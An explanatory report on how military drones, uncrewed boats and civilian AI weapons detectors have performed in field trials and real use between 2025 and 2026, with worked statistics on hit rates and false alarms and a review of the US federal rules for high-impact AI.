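A drone with perfect target-recognition software can still miss because its battery overheats, a ridge blocks its radio link or its operator has too little training. Such problems and bugs in control software explain most of the failures with a known cause in recent American trials. Short demonstrations rarely reveal them. In July 2026, two scouts flew a small drone for reporters at Fort Irwin, an Army training ground in California's Mojave Desert. It stayed within several hundred yards of them and landed after exactly two minutes, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). On their first day there, the scouts had tried to carry the drone's case and 11 batteries to an observation post, but the climb exhausted them and they settled on carrying two batteries.

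Four groups of trials in 2025 and 2026 included difficulties that demonstrations usually leave out.

| Trials | Run by | Systems tested | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off California, May to July 2025 | US Navy | Uncrewed boats | Boats and software from several companies had to work together |
| Alaska, June 2025 | Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's commercial technology hub | Two long-range attack drones | Jamming |
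| Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, November 2025 | US Air Force | Altius, a winged drone made by Anduril | Release from an aircraft in flight |
| Fort Irwin, July 2026 | US Army | Drones, driverless vehicles and a new command network | Heat, ordinary soldiers and an opposing regiment free to act |

### Uncrewed boats off California

In April 2025, the Navy's purchasing unit for uncrewed boats called a demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea Technologies' boats "a major step forward". In July, a boat stalled during a Navy test. Jeans reported for Reuters in August that while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea had built one of the boats and its rival Saronic the other. A few weeks before the collision, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The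 captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention.

The collision is well documented. Reuters had videos of it, and TRT World reports that two sources confirmed the videos and that the landscape and the name on one hull matched other images. The evidence for the cause is much weaker because it comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software.

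That kind of breakdown is easy to miss in a demonstration by a single company. On the boat, one firm's computer runs the engine and rudder, and another firm's software sends it a speed and a heading. Each may work well alone, but if the connection between them drops and the engine computer keeps following its last order, the boat continues at full speed and the other firm's software can't control it.

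After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomous software, according to two of Jeans's sources. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and the pause doesn't prove its software was at fault. Reuters didn't report whether the moving boat had detected the stalled one, so the moving boat's AI may have failed too.

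In an earlier test, in May, more than a dozen boats running Lattice, Anduril's command software, stopped automatically because they hadn't followed their instructions. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* cites the Wall Street Journal for that figure. Anduril confirmed that a software fault meant "several" boats had to be towed to shore, and said it fixed the fault before testing resumed.

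The boats stopped because they had gone into a fail-safe mode, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Stopping is usually safer than continuing when a boat loses its instructions, but the July collision involved a boat that had stopped, and in a war an idle boat would be an easy target.

American officials often cite Ukraine's success against Russia's Black Sea Fleet as a reason to buy uncrewed boats. Jeans notes that the Ukrainian boats are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, while the US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, which can cost a few million dollars. Ukraine's record is therefore good evidence that cheap, remote-controlled boats work, but much weaker evidence that the Navy's autonomous boats will.

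### Jamming in Alaska

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio signal to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back video. Most drones also use satellite signals to work out their position. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Spoofing sends false satellite signals so that the drone miscalculates its position.

In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from a target with a jammer beside it, and both transmit at the same power. The jammer's signal will be stronger than the pilot's over the drone's last five kilometres. If the jammer is ten times as powerful, its signal will be stronger over the last 7.6 kilometres. Better antennas and radios help the pilot, but the link is still most likely to fail on the final approach, when an error of a few metres can make the drone miss.

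For a project called Artemis, the Defense Innovation Unit wanted attack drones that could operate despite jamming. It put four companies under contract within seven months, and in June 2025 it spent four days testing drones from two of them at a range in Alaska. Defense News watched as testers checked whether the drones could find, track and hit a target while jammers disrupted their navigation and communications.

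Neither drone did well under jamming. AV, formerly AeroVironment, had introduced its Red Dragon a month earlier as a drone designed for large-scale manufacture. The Red Dragon can navigate without satellites, but on the second day it repeatedly failed to find its target and finally crashed into a hill. The other drone, Dragoon's Sender, flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Both drones were getting closer to their targets by the end of the trial.

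Trent Emeneker, who led the project, said it was too early to tell why the drones had underperformed, because jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways. For example, a program that works with a clean signal may crash when the signal is garbled, and testers might then blame the jammer for a software bug that is quick to fix. Defense News did not report the number of runs or hits. The trial is good evidence that neither drone was ready that week, but not of how often either would hit a target under jamming.

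Emeneker also said that he wanted an affordable drone that an army could throw away, not a perfect one. This is a reasonable standard. If each drone has a 40% chance of hitting, an army needs to send five to have at least a 90% chance of one or more hits. If each has a 15% chance, it needs to send 15. However, this calculation assumes that the drones fail independently, and a jammer that defeats one drone may defeat all the others of the same model.

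The project's other two companies were Ukrainian, each working with an American software firm. They tested their drones in real operations in Ukraine. By the time of the Alaska trial, one had met its contract's testing requirements, and Russia had destroyed the other's factory.

### Anduril's crashes and its reply

In November 2025, an Air Force plane released an Altius drone over Florida, and it fell 8,000 feet nose first into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes but gives no cause for either. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced that it would spend up to $50 million on more Altius drones.

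Anduril had other setbacks that year. In January, one of its Ghost X helicopters spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany, which the company blamed on a rotor problem. In August, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of its uncrewed fighter jet before a planned test flight, and one of its interceptor drones crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. The two known causes were mechanical, so better AI would not have prevented those failures.

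Anduril answered in a long blog post, which Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes at length. "We do fail … a lot," Anduril wrote. It said that more than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and it accused reporters of presenting a few setbacks as proof that the whole company was failing. It compared a crash to a Starship rocket exploding at launch, which looks bad but helps engineers learn. It also said that a check during one Altius trial had revealed a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously, and that engineers stopped the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later.

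Much of this is fair, because a company that tests its drones to their limits will crash more of them than one that flies only on calm days. Semafor's technology columnist thought Anduril was doing very well if the worst criticism was that its products sometimes fail in testing. But soldiers in Ukraine also complained about the Altius, which Anduril had described as ready for battle and had already sent there.

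The reply also doesn't include the number of drops, which is needed to judge the two crashes. Two crashes might be acceptable for a cheap drone if there were 200 drops, but would be a disaster if there were only two. Anduril said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours but didn't say how many flights had ended badly, and Reuters couldn't find out. Flight hours are a poor guide to an attack drone's performance, because uneventful surveillance can account for most of them.

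Anduril said that one Army brigade flew the Ghost X for more than 200 hours on nearly 400 sorties, an average of about half an hour each. According to the company, the brigade "performed 300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without the drone. The published reply gives no method for measuring effectiveness. Comparing soldiers who have a drone with soldiers who have none shows that the drone is useful, but not how often it fails. An Army spokesman said that the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at altitude, but that units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

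### Fort Irwin without the makers

Project Convergence is the Army's largest recurring experiment with new technology. The Army strictly controlled earlier rounds, which made it hard to tell whether equipment would survive combat. It allowed much more "free play" in the July 2026 exercise, as Borgeson reports in *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). More than 9,700 people took part, most of them from the 4th Infantry Division. For ten days, the division fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, a Fort Irwin unit that specialises in playing the enemy. The Army also kept the drones' makers out of the training area, so soldiers had to make repairs themselves.

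Heat caused some of the worst problems. A senior Army commander put the temperature at about 43°C, and Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* cites a peak of 50.5°C from the Telegraph. Batteries performed poorly. Some Starlink satellite terminals overheated and carried less data, so soldiers draped wet T-shirts over the antennas, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Sergeant Ramontez Bennett found that the Bolt-M, an Anduril attack drone, overheated if it hovered for long while he searched for targets. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was speeding up changes to the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures. Another drone, the water-cooled Perimeter 8, worked day and night, so at least one maker had already solved the engineering problem.

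High ridges cut drones off from their operators. The division comes from the plains of Colorado and wasn't used to such terrain. Scouts sometimes had to carry an antenna up a hill to restore the link, which risked revealing their position. The opposing force also used jammers, which made the video unreliable until the operators flew the drones higher. A Shadow surveillance drone kept its link when the opposing force tried to jam it.

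Several soldiers flew their drones much shorter distances than the makers advertise. Anduril says the Bolt-M has a range of more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far. These flights don't disprove Anduril's figure, because the soldiers shared the sky with the rest of the division, had short windows in which to fly, and chose to practise more launches over shorter distances. But nobody tested the full range under those conditions.

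Makers and soldiers disagreed about some faults. A corporal said that the Rogue 1, a drone made by Teledyne FLIR, took up to ten minutes to set up and had a 30-second delay. A Teledyne spokesman called the delay "suspect" and said the company had been given very little time to train the operators. He may be right about the training, but the Army will also send hurriedly trained soldiers to war, so a drone that works only for experts is still a problem for the Army. To identify the causes of faults, the Army's test command compared soldiers' complaints with the systems' digital logs. If a soldier reports a frozen screen, for example, the log may help testers tell whether the software crashed or the network was overloaded.

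Some drones worked as their makers promised. A platoon leader who had lost two of his armoured vehicles on the first day used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles without exposing his few remaining soldiers. One troop had three drones that a single operator could fly together. The scouts said their drone hadn't crashed since they started using an antenna that extended its range.

The exercise barely tested target-recognition AI, because soldiers identified most targets themselves from the video. A few drones could track a target automatically or fly home after losing their link. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that soldiers had only partly used the drones' autonomy and AI tools, according to Sky News Arabia. It also described a drone from another company, Theiss UAV Solutions, whose crew waited for its battery to charge and then took ten more minutes to launch it. Ukrainian soldiers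 can launch a drone of the same size in under a minute.

The AI-enabled command network got better reviews. Military officials told the Journal that data-sharing tools had cut the time to plan missions and brief troops by two thirds. But these officials work for the organisation that is buying the network, and the published accounts don't report which tasks they timed or whether the faster plans were as good. *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), a summary of the American coverage in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, adds that digital maps were sometimes unavailable.

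It was also unclear which equipment was on the network. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected, but the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed either thought their drones weren't or didn't know. On 29 July, as the exercise ended, the Army announced that the network was ready for more units, even though the division's commander called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Nearly two weeks later, the Army's test command told DefenseScoop that it was still working on the results and had nothing to share. The Army had therefore decided to expand the network before its evaluators published any results, and perhaps before they finished their analysis.

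### What terminal guidance does

Ukrainian crews and drone makers have tried many ways around Russian jamming. They can change frequency, use radios that hop rapidly between frequencies, or send up a second drone to relay the signal over a hill. Some drones trail a long optical fibre that carries commands and video. Jammers can't affect the fibre, but it adds weight and can snag or break. A drone can also navigate without satellites by matching the ground below it to stored pictures.

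Terminal guidance lets the drone finish an attack after it loses its radio link. The pilot flies towards the target, marks it on the screen while the picture is still clear, and tells the drone to attack. The software stores that patch of the picture. In each new frame, it searches the surrounding area for the closest match and measures how far the target has moved. At 25 metres a second, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target has to track it without the pilot for 20 seconds.

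A missile or drone can hit a moving truck by steering so that its bearing to the truck stays constant. Sailors know that if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two ships will collide. When the bearing to the truck changes, the missile or drone turns in the same direction, usually three to five times as fast as the bearing is changing, until the bearing stops changing. Flying straight at the truck's current position takes longer because the truck keeps moving.

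Tracking a target is much easier than recognizing one. The tracker follows a patch of the image that a person has chosen, so it doesn't need to recognize a tank in snow. But it can lose the patch if smoke or a tree hides the target, or switch to a similar patch nearby. Unstable video, such as the HX-2's, makes both errors more likely. Once the link is gone, the pilot can't stop the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

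Some systems let the drone choose a target without a pilot marking it. The software then has to handle all the problems of recognition, including camouflage and decoys.

### What a hit rate includes

Companies can make terminal guidance sound better than it is by choosing where to start counting. Suppose an army launches 100 drones. Ten have technical faults, jamming stops another 27 on the way, and 13 find no target, which leaves 50 that start a final approach. If 30% of those hit under a pilot's control, the army gets 15 hits. If terminal guidance raises this to 80%, it gets 40. The maker can truthfully advertise an 80% success rate, while the army gets hits from 40% of the drones it launches. (These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any published hit rate.)

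It is rarely clear which kind of rate the public figures from Ukraine measure. Anduril said that early in the war jamming had left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10% to 15%, but it didn't say how these rates were calculated. The company also has an interest in a low figure, which makes its own early troubles look normal and any later improvement look larger. It gave no matching rate for its redesigned drones, so readers can't tell from its reply how much they improved.

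Helsing's HX-2 succeeded in five of 14 deployments. If its true hit rate were 15%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of doing at least that well, so it probably did better than the drones Anduril described. But the two companies' drones flew at different stages of the war, and probably against different jammers. Terminal guidance also can't help if technical faults like the HX-2's stop a drone before it finds a target.

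Neither company's figure separates flights with terminal guidance from flights without it. To measure the difference, an army would have to fly both kinds of drone in the same sector during the same weeks and assign them to missions at random. Otherwise, crews may save the more expensive drones for clear days and valuable, well-jammed targets, which would bias the comparison in ways that are hard to correct. If the true rates were 15% and 30%, the army would need about 120 flights of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Ukraine flies enough drones to do this quickly, but a peacetime army would find it expensive.

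### Learning in Ukraine

Anduril's Ghost shows that use in combat can improve a drone. The company sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war, and Russian jamming frustrated the soldiers who flew them. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how the terrain and jammed satellite signals could throw the drone off course. Its engineers worked with Ukrainian units, redesigned the drone and delivered the Ghost X in December 2023. Anduril says the new model met higher standards in Ukraine and in the US government's jamming tests.

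The process was slow and unreliable. The redesign took until the second year of the war. In January 2025, more than a year after the Ghost X first reached the front, one spun out of control in Germany because of a rotor problem unrelated to jamming.

The Altius did worse with some of its users. Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023. In 2024 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using them because they often lost their links and failed to hit targets, according to razomua.media. Yet in 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to supply more, and its defence ministry said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. Both accounts could be true, because a drone over open sea has no ridges to block its link, and the Navy may have received a newer version. Without results from either service, outsiders can't tell whether the Altius improved or was used for easier missions.

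A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said in November 2024 that 96% of the one million drones deployed at the front that year were made in Ukraine. This fits the idea that makers close to the fighting learn faster, but price must also matter, and an army that needs a million drones will buy what local factories can produce. Crews learn from the fighting too. In an exercise in Germany earlier in 2026, Ukrainian drone operators knocked an American armoured brigade out of a simulated battle, according to Sky News Arabia. Much of their advantage would disappear if an army gave the same drones to soldiers with two days' training.

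Ukrainian methods also suit a war fought from fixed positions. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the think tank CSIS, told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian troops mostly hold such positions and know roughly where the enemy is. American soldiers expect to carry their drones as they advance, so weight would matter much more to them. A Ukrainian crew that keeps a dozen batteries in a bunker would have no reason to complain about weight.

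Engineers who watch their drones fail in combat do sometimes fix them, which may still encourage supporters of early fielding. But a drone that hits 40% of its targets in March may hit 20% in June because Russia has changed its jammers, even if every software update improved the drone. To measure how much the updates helped, testers would have to fly the old and new versions against the same jammers.

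### Why the public record is incomplete

Most of the failures in these trials became public because a reporter obtained a video or a document, or happened to be there. Anduril published its account after Reuters had asked about the crashes. In September 2026, Iran itself revealed that it had captured an Anduril undersea drone by putting it on display. The company's founder, Palmer Luckey, replied that the drone had operated successfully for thousands of hours and that its designers had expected some captures (Binnie, *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*). He may be right, but the capture doesn't show whether the drone malfunctioned.

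This kind of reporting can exaggerate failure, because a crash makes a better story than an uneventful flight. Companies and armies tend to exaggerate success. Videos that crews post also show many more hits than misses, because a drone that hits its target often sends back pictures until the last second, while one that loses its link may send nothing. The crew may not know why a screen went black, since jamming, a flat battery and a loose cable can all look the same from the ground.

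Armies also have good reasons for secrecy. Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that the effectiveness of their weapons is restricted information. If they published hit rates for each drone and sector, Russia would learn which of its jammers worked.

The most useful public record would count every launch, including those that crews abandoned. For each flight, it would give the software version, the general conditions, whether the drone faced jamming, whether terminal guidance took over, the outcome, and the stage at which any failure occurred. An army could publish totals for each software version after six months, when details of the jamming would be less useful to an enemy. An independent tester with access to the secret records could check that nobody had left out failed flights.

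The US Army could start by publishing results from Fort Irwin, where most of the failures involved no wartime secrets. More than 100 assessors recorded results there, including numerical data, according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. Even a short table of each model's launches, lost links, overheated drones and hits would let a buyer compare the Bolt-M's 12-mile range with how it performed for soldiers in July.

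## Do weapons detectors and other civilian systems work outside trials?

Soldiers who search a battlefield for tanks can expect to find some, but a weapons detector at a school may scan every pupil for years before one of them brings a gun. Unless its false-alarm rate is extremely low, nearly all its alarms will be false. The school will also learn very little about how many guns the detector would miss.

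### How gates and cameras detect weapons

An entrance gate creates a weak magnetic field between two posts, and sensors measure how metal passing through disturbs it. An ordinary metal detector raises an alarm whenever the disturbance exceeds a set level, so visitors have to empty their pockets. An AI gate uses a classifier trained to tell guns and large knives from keys and phones, so visitors can keep walking with their bags on. This matters to a school that has to admit 1,500 pupils before the first lesson. The best-known maker, Evolv Technology, had more than 2,000 of its Express gates in use when it released version 6.0.

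Camera-based detectors search security video for the shape of a gun. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have a three-year, $2.6 million contract to run Omnilert on 7,000 cameras, according to The Banner, a local news site. When the software flags a gun, it alerts principals and safety assistants in the building and security staff in the central office. ZeroEyes, a rival company, first sends the image to its own operations centre, where military and police veterans decide whether the threat is real. The company claims in a press release, *Trinity Catholic School Becomes First Private School in Arkansas* (2026), that its alerts can go out three to five seconds after detection.

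Camera-based detection can help only once someone has taken out a gun in view of a camera. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing another student and then himself. Omnilert's gun detection software was running at the school but raised no alarm because the gun was never in view of a camera with detection switched on, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Omnilert now advises schools to switch on detection on every eligible camera where they can. That would cover more of a building, but even an alert five seconds after the first shot would have left only 12 seconds before the last.

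In a simple trial, staff carry test guns and ordinary belongings through the gate or past the camera and count the alarms. They learn how often the system detects those guns, carried in those ways, and how often it mistakes those belongings for weapons. In everyday use, missed guns are hard to count because nobody searches the people who pass without an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100,000 people walk through a gate and ten of them carry guns. The gate detects 95% of guns and has a false-alarm rate of 4%. It will raise about 9.5 true alarms and 4,000 false ones, so about one in 420 alarms (0.24%) will be correct. With the same gate, that share would be much higher in places where guns are more common.

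| People carrying guns | True alarms per 100,000 people | False alarms per 100,000 people | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 4,000 | 0.24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 3,960 | 19% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 3,600 | 73% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,000 | 96% |

The odds that an alarm is right equal the odds that a person carries a gun, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. For this gate, the detection rate of 95% divided by the false-alarm rate of 4% is about 24, so an alarm raises the odds of a gun from one in 10,000 to about 24 in 10,000.

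The last row of the table could describe a trial. If 100 of 200 volunteers carry planted guns, the gate will raise about 95 true alarms and four false ones, so nearly all its alarms will be correct. Testers need many guns to measure the detection rate, but precision would be lower at a school, where a much smaller share of visitors carry guns. A hundred unarmed volunteers are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Four false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%, or about 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms for every 100,000 unarmed visitors.

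Detecting more guns would hardly improve the precision. Even if a gate caught all ten, only 0.25% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could raise only one false alarm for about every 10,500 people. To show that it met this standard, testers would have to send about 31,500 unarmed people through without a false alarm.

False alarms can be an even bigger problem for camera systems because they check so many images. If each of Baltimore County's 7,000 cameras checked one image a second for seven hours a day, the software would classify about 176 million images daily. A hypothetical error rate of one in ten million would still produce about 18 false alarms a day.

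A detector with low precision can still be useful if each alarm takes little effort to resolve. If a guard needs 30 seconds to look in a bag, checking 4,000 false alarms among 100,000 visitors takes about 33 hours of work. A stadium can manage that, but it could not manage 4,000 visits from armed police.

### New York's subway pilot

In the summer of 2024, New York City tried Evolv's gates at 20 subway stations for 30 days. CBS News reported that Mayor Eric Adams had predicted every turnstile would eventually be able to identify someone carrying a gun. The police released their results after several requests from City & State (2024), a magazine about New York politics. The 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns, and 118 scans (4.29%) were false alarms.

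The 4.29% false alarm rate is the pilot's most useful result, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 5.1%. At three million rides a day, roughly the subway's traffic, that rate would mean nearly 129,000 daily false alarms. If all 12 knives set off alarms, 12 of 130 alarms were correct, or about 9%. amNewYork noted that the police had not made clear whether the false alarms were for suspected knives or suspected guns.

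The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the scanners from the start, called the pilot "objectively a failure", partly because the gates found no guns. But if one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, there was about a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 scans involved a gun, so even a perfect gate would probably have found nothing. The police didn't disclose how long each scan took, how many officers the gates needed or how many riders refused a scan, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Riders with guns had the most reason to refuse. The pilot measured how often the gates raise false alarms, but it can't show how well they detect guns.

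### The case against Evolv's advertising

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of making "false or unsupported claims" to schools and other customers, according to the law-firm site Inside Global Tech. Evolv had advertised that its gates would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut staffing costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that the gates had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, while flagging harmless items, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. Because the gates detect only metal, the FTC also called Evolv's claim that they were not metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction", in a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

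The first two promises conflict, because an alarm threshold low enough to catch small knives will usually stop more pupils with laptops. Evolv could have published its detection and false-alarm rates at each setting and let schools choose.

Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The proposed settlement let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It barred the company from making false claims about the accuracy of its gates, but schools could keep using them.

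### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

In October 2025, Omnilert's weapons detector flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen as a possible gunman outside Kenwood High School. Allen had put an empty Doritos bag in his pocket after football practice. Minutes later, police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, he told The Banner.

The principal said in a letter reported by CNN that the district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert. According to district records cited by Particle News, a news aggregator, the software flagged Allen at 7:04 p.m. and staff cancelled the alert by 7:06, but the principal reported it at 7:17 and police arrived at around 7:23. If those times are right, staff corrected the software within two minutes, but the school failed to act on the correction before police arrived about a quarter of an hour later.

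Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that the perceived threat was Allen's hand movement, not the bag, as early reports had said, according to The Banner. The inspector general also found that the software had not discriminated by race, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. A single image can't show whether the software is biased in general. Testing that would require comparing false-alarm rates for Black and white pupils across many images taken in similar light.

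School officials and Omnilert said the technology had worked as intended. This was true in the narrow sense that the software is supposed to flag doubtful images for people to check. But the district bought it to protect pupils, and a test of whether it does so has to include what happens after the alarm, until police arrive or a guard decides not to call them.

### The makers' defence

Makers can point to real guns that their systems have found. *Gun Found At McKinney High* (WBAP, 2026) reports that an Evolv gate detected a firearm at McKinney High School in Texas in November 2026 and that the authorities charged a student. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose AI system identified six real firearms. Each of these finds may have prevented a shooting, and a school board might accept thousands of bag checks for one of them.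 But we can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many guns the systems missed, and an ordinary metal detector might have found the guns they did find.

Human verification is a stronger defence for cameras. If reviewers kept all 9.5 true alarms from the earlier example and rejected 99% of the 4,000 false ones, about 19% of the alerts they passed on would be right, up from 0.24%. A school could reasonably prefer that to unchecked alarms, although about four in five alerts would still be false. ZeroEyes's press release describes its reviewers' training and speed but not their error rate.

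A gate may also deter people from bringing guns, in which case finding none could mean success. This is plausible, but the effect would be hard to attribute to the AI, since a realistic gate that was switched off might deter people just as well. To measure deterrence, a district could install gates at randomly chosen schools and compare them with the other schools on how many guns are found by other means, such as tips and locker searches. Guns in schools are so rare that the study would need many schools and several years.

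The newest evidence is mostly individual cases. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI detectors have prevented shootings in real settings such as schools. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train a new detector called Wi-AI, then disabled it because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school was in effect testing the detector during live use. It noticed the false alarms quickly, but it could have first run the detector with its alerts turned off.

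Sales have continued despite the thin evidence. Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Its gates and a bag scanner have a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology, which gives legal protection against some claims.

### Counter-drone systems and the El Paso laser

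Drone detectors also search for something rare, and the response to an alarm can be far more dangerous. Radar picks up many small objects, including birds, balloons and legal drones. Software can check the radar echo for flutter from spinning rotors, and a receiver can scan for a drone's control signal. A balloon has no rotors and drifts with the wind, but a metallic party balloon reflects radar well. A drone on a pre-programmed route may send no signal, so operators can't assume a silent object is harmless.

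On 11 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, but lifted it within hours. The Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use an anti-drone laser earlier that week, according to two anonymous sources cited in *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026). The Transportation Secretary blamed a drug cartel's drone and declared the threat "neutralized". A US official told NPR (2026) that CBP had shot down what it thought was a cartel drone, but that the object now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon.

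The object CBP fired at was probably a balloon, but this is not certain. One of two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also said it was a balloon. But the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported two weeks later that CBP's shot had not hit a target. All these accounts agree that CBP fired the laser, but they differ on what, if anything, it hit.

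Public information doesn't establish whether software or a person identified the object as a drone, so the El Paso incident can't count as evidence that automated classification failed. A crew watching a bright dot on a screen could easily make the same mistake. To find the cause, investigators would need the sensor recordings, any label and confidence score the software gave, and the operators' reasons for firing.

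In the second incident, later that month, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to CBP, according to members of Congress. This was a different kind of error, because a classifier could have correctly labelled the object a drone without preventing the shot. The crew also needed to know whose drone it was. Agencies can solve much of that problem by sharing flight plans and fitting their drones with transponders. A trial that scores only whether a system can tell drones from balloons would not reveal this kind of failure.

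### The federal rules for civilian AI

The main US rules for civilian agencies are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept much of its approach. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

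The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The budget office presumes this includes weapons detection in law enforcement, security at government buildings and the use of force that could seriously injure people. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

Before deployment, an agency must test the system in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". For a weapons gate, that should mean estimating how many false alarms it would produce when a realistic share of people carry weapons. The agency must also assess the system's likely effects, and someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review that assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor for changes in the system or its surroundings, train the operators, and offer people a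 human review and an appeal where appropriate. If the system doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using it.

There are several ways around these duties.

| Exemption | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A listed use is not really high-impact | A written explanation and a public summary | An official of the agency |
| Waiver of a requirement | Complying would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The agency's chief AI officer, who must recertify it each year |
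| Pilot | Limited scale and duration, with a choice to opt out when possible | The agency's chief AI officer |
| National security system | The AI is a component of one | The memorandum doesn't apply |

The budget office can ask to see the determinations, and agencies must report waivers to it within 30 days, but neither needs its approval. M-25-21 also sets no maximum false-alarm rate or minimum number of trials.

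The national security exemption leaves military systems under the Pentagon's own rules. GAO found in October 2026 that those rules still needed clearer roles and more staff to carry them out. The exemption may or may not cover a laser that CBP borrows from the Pentagon. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not have required New York's police or Baltimore County's schools to test anything.

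### How agencies had complied by late 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses and retired or pulled back four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update. Agencies issued almost no waivers, but their use of other exemptions makes that less reassuring.

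In January, the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active high-impact AI uses and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but decided were not, FedScoop reported. Its update came in July, more than three months late. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had deleted the entries on safeguards for a licence-plate tracking tool and moved it back to pilot status, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason. The department also retired a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water and upgraded one airport-security tool to high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Some of these changes may be sound, but outsiders can't tell which ones are.

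Officials also disagree about what counts as high-impact. The Small Business Administration ran a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraudulent pandemic loans. The agency's managers said the model was not high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, but its inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. In August, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Both cases depend on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. An agency can argue that it isn't whenever an official makes the final decision, even if the official rarely departs from the software's advice.

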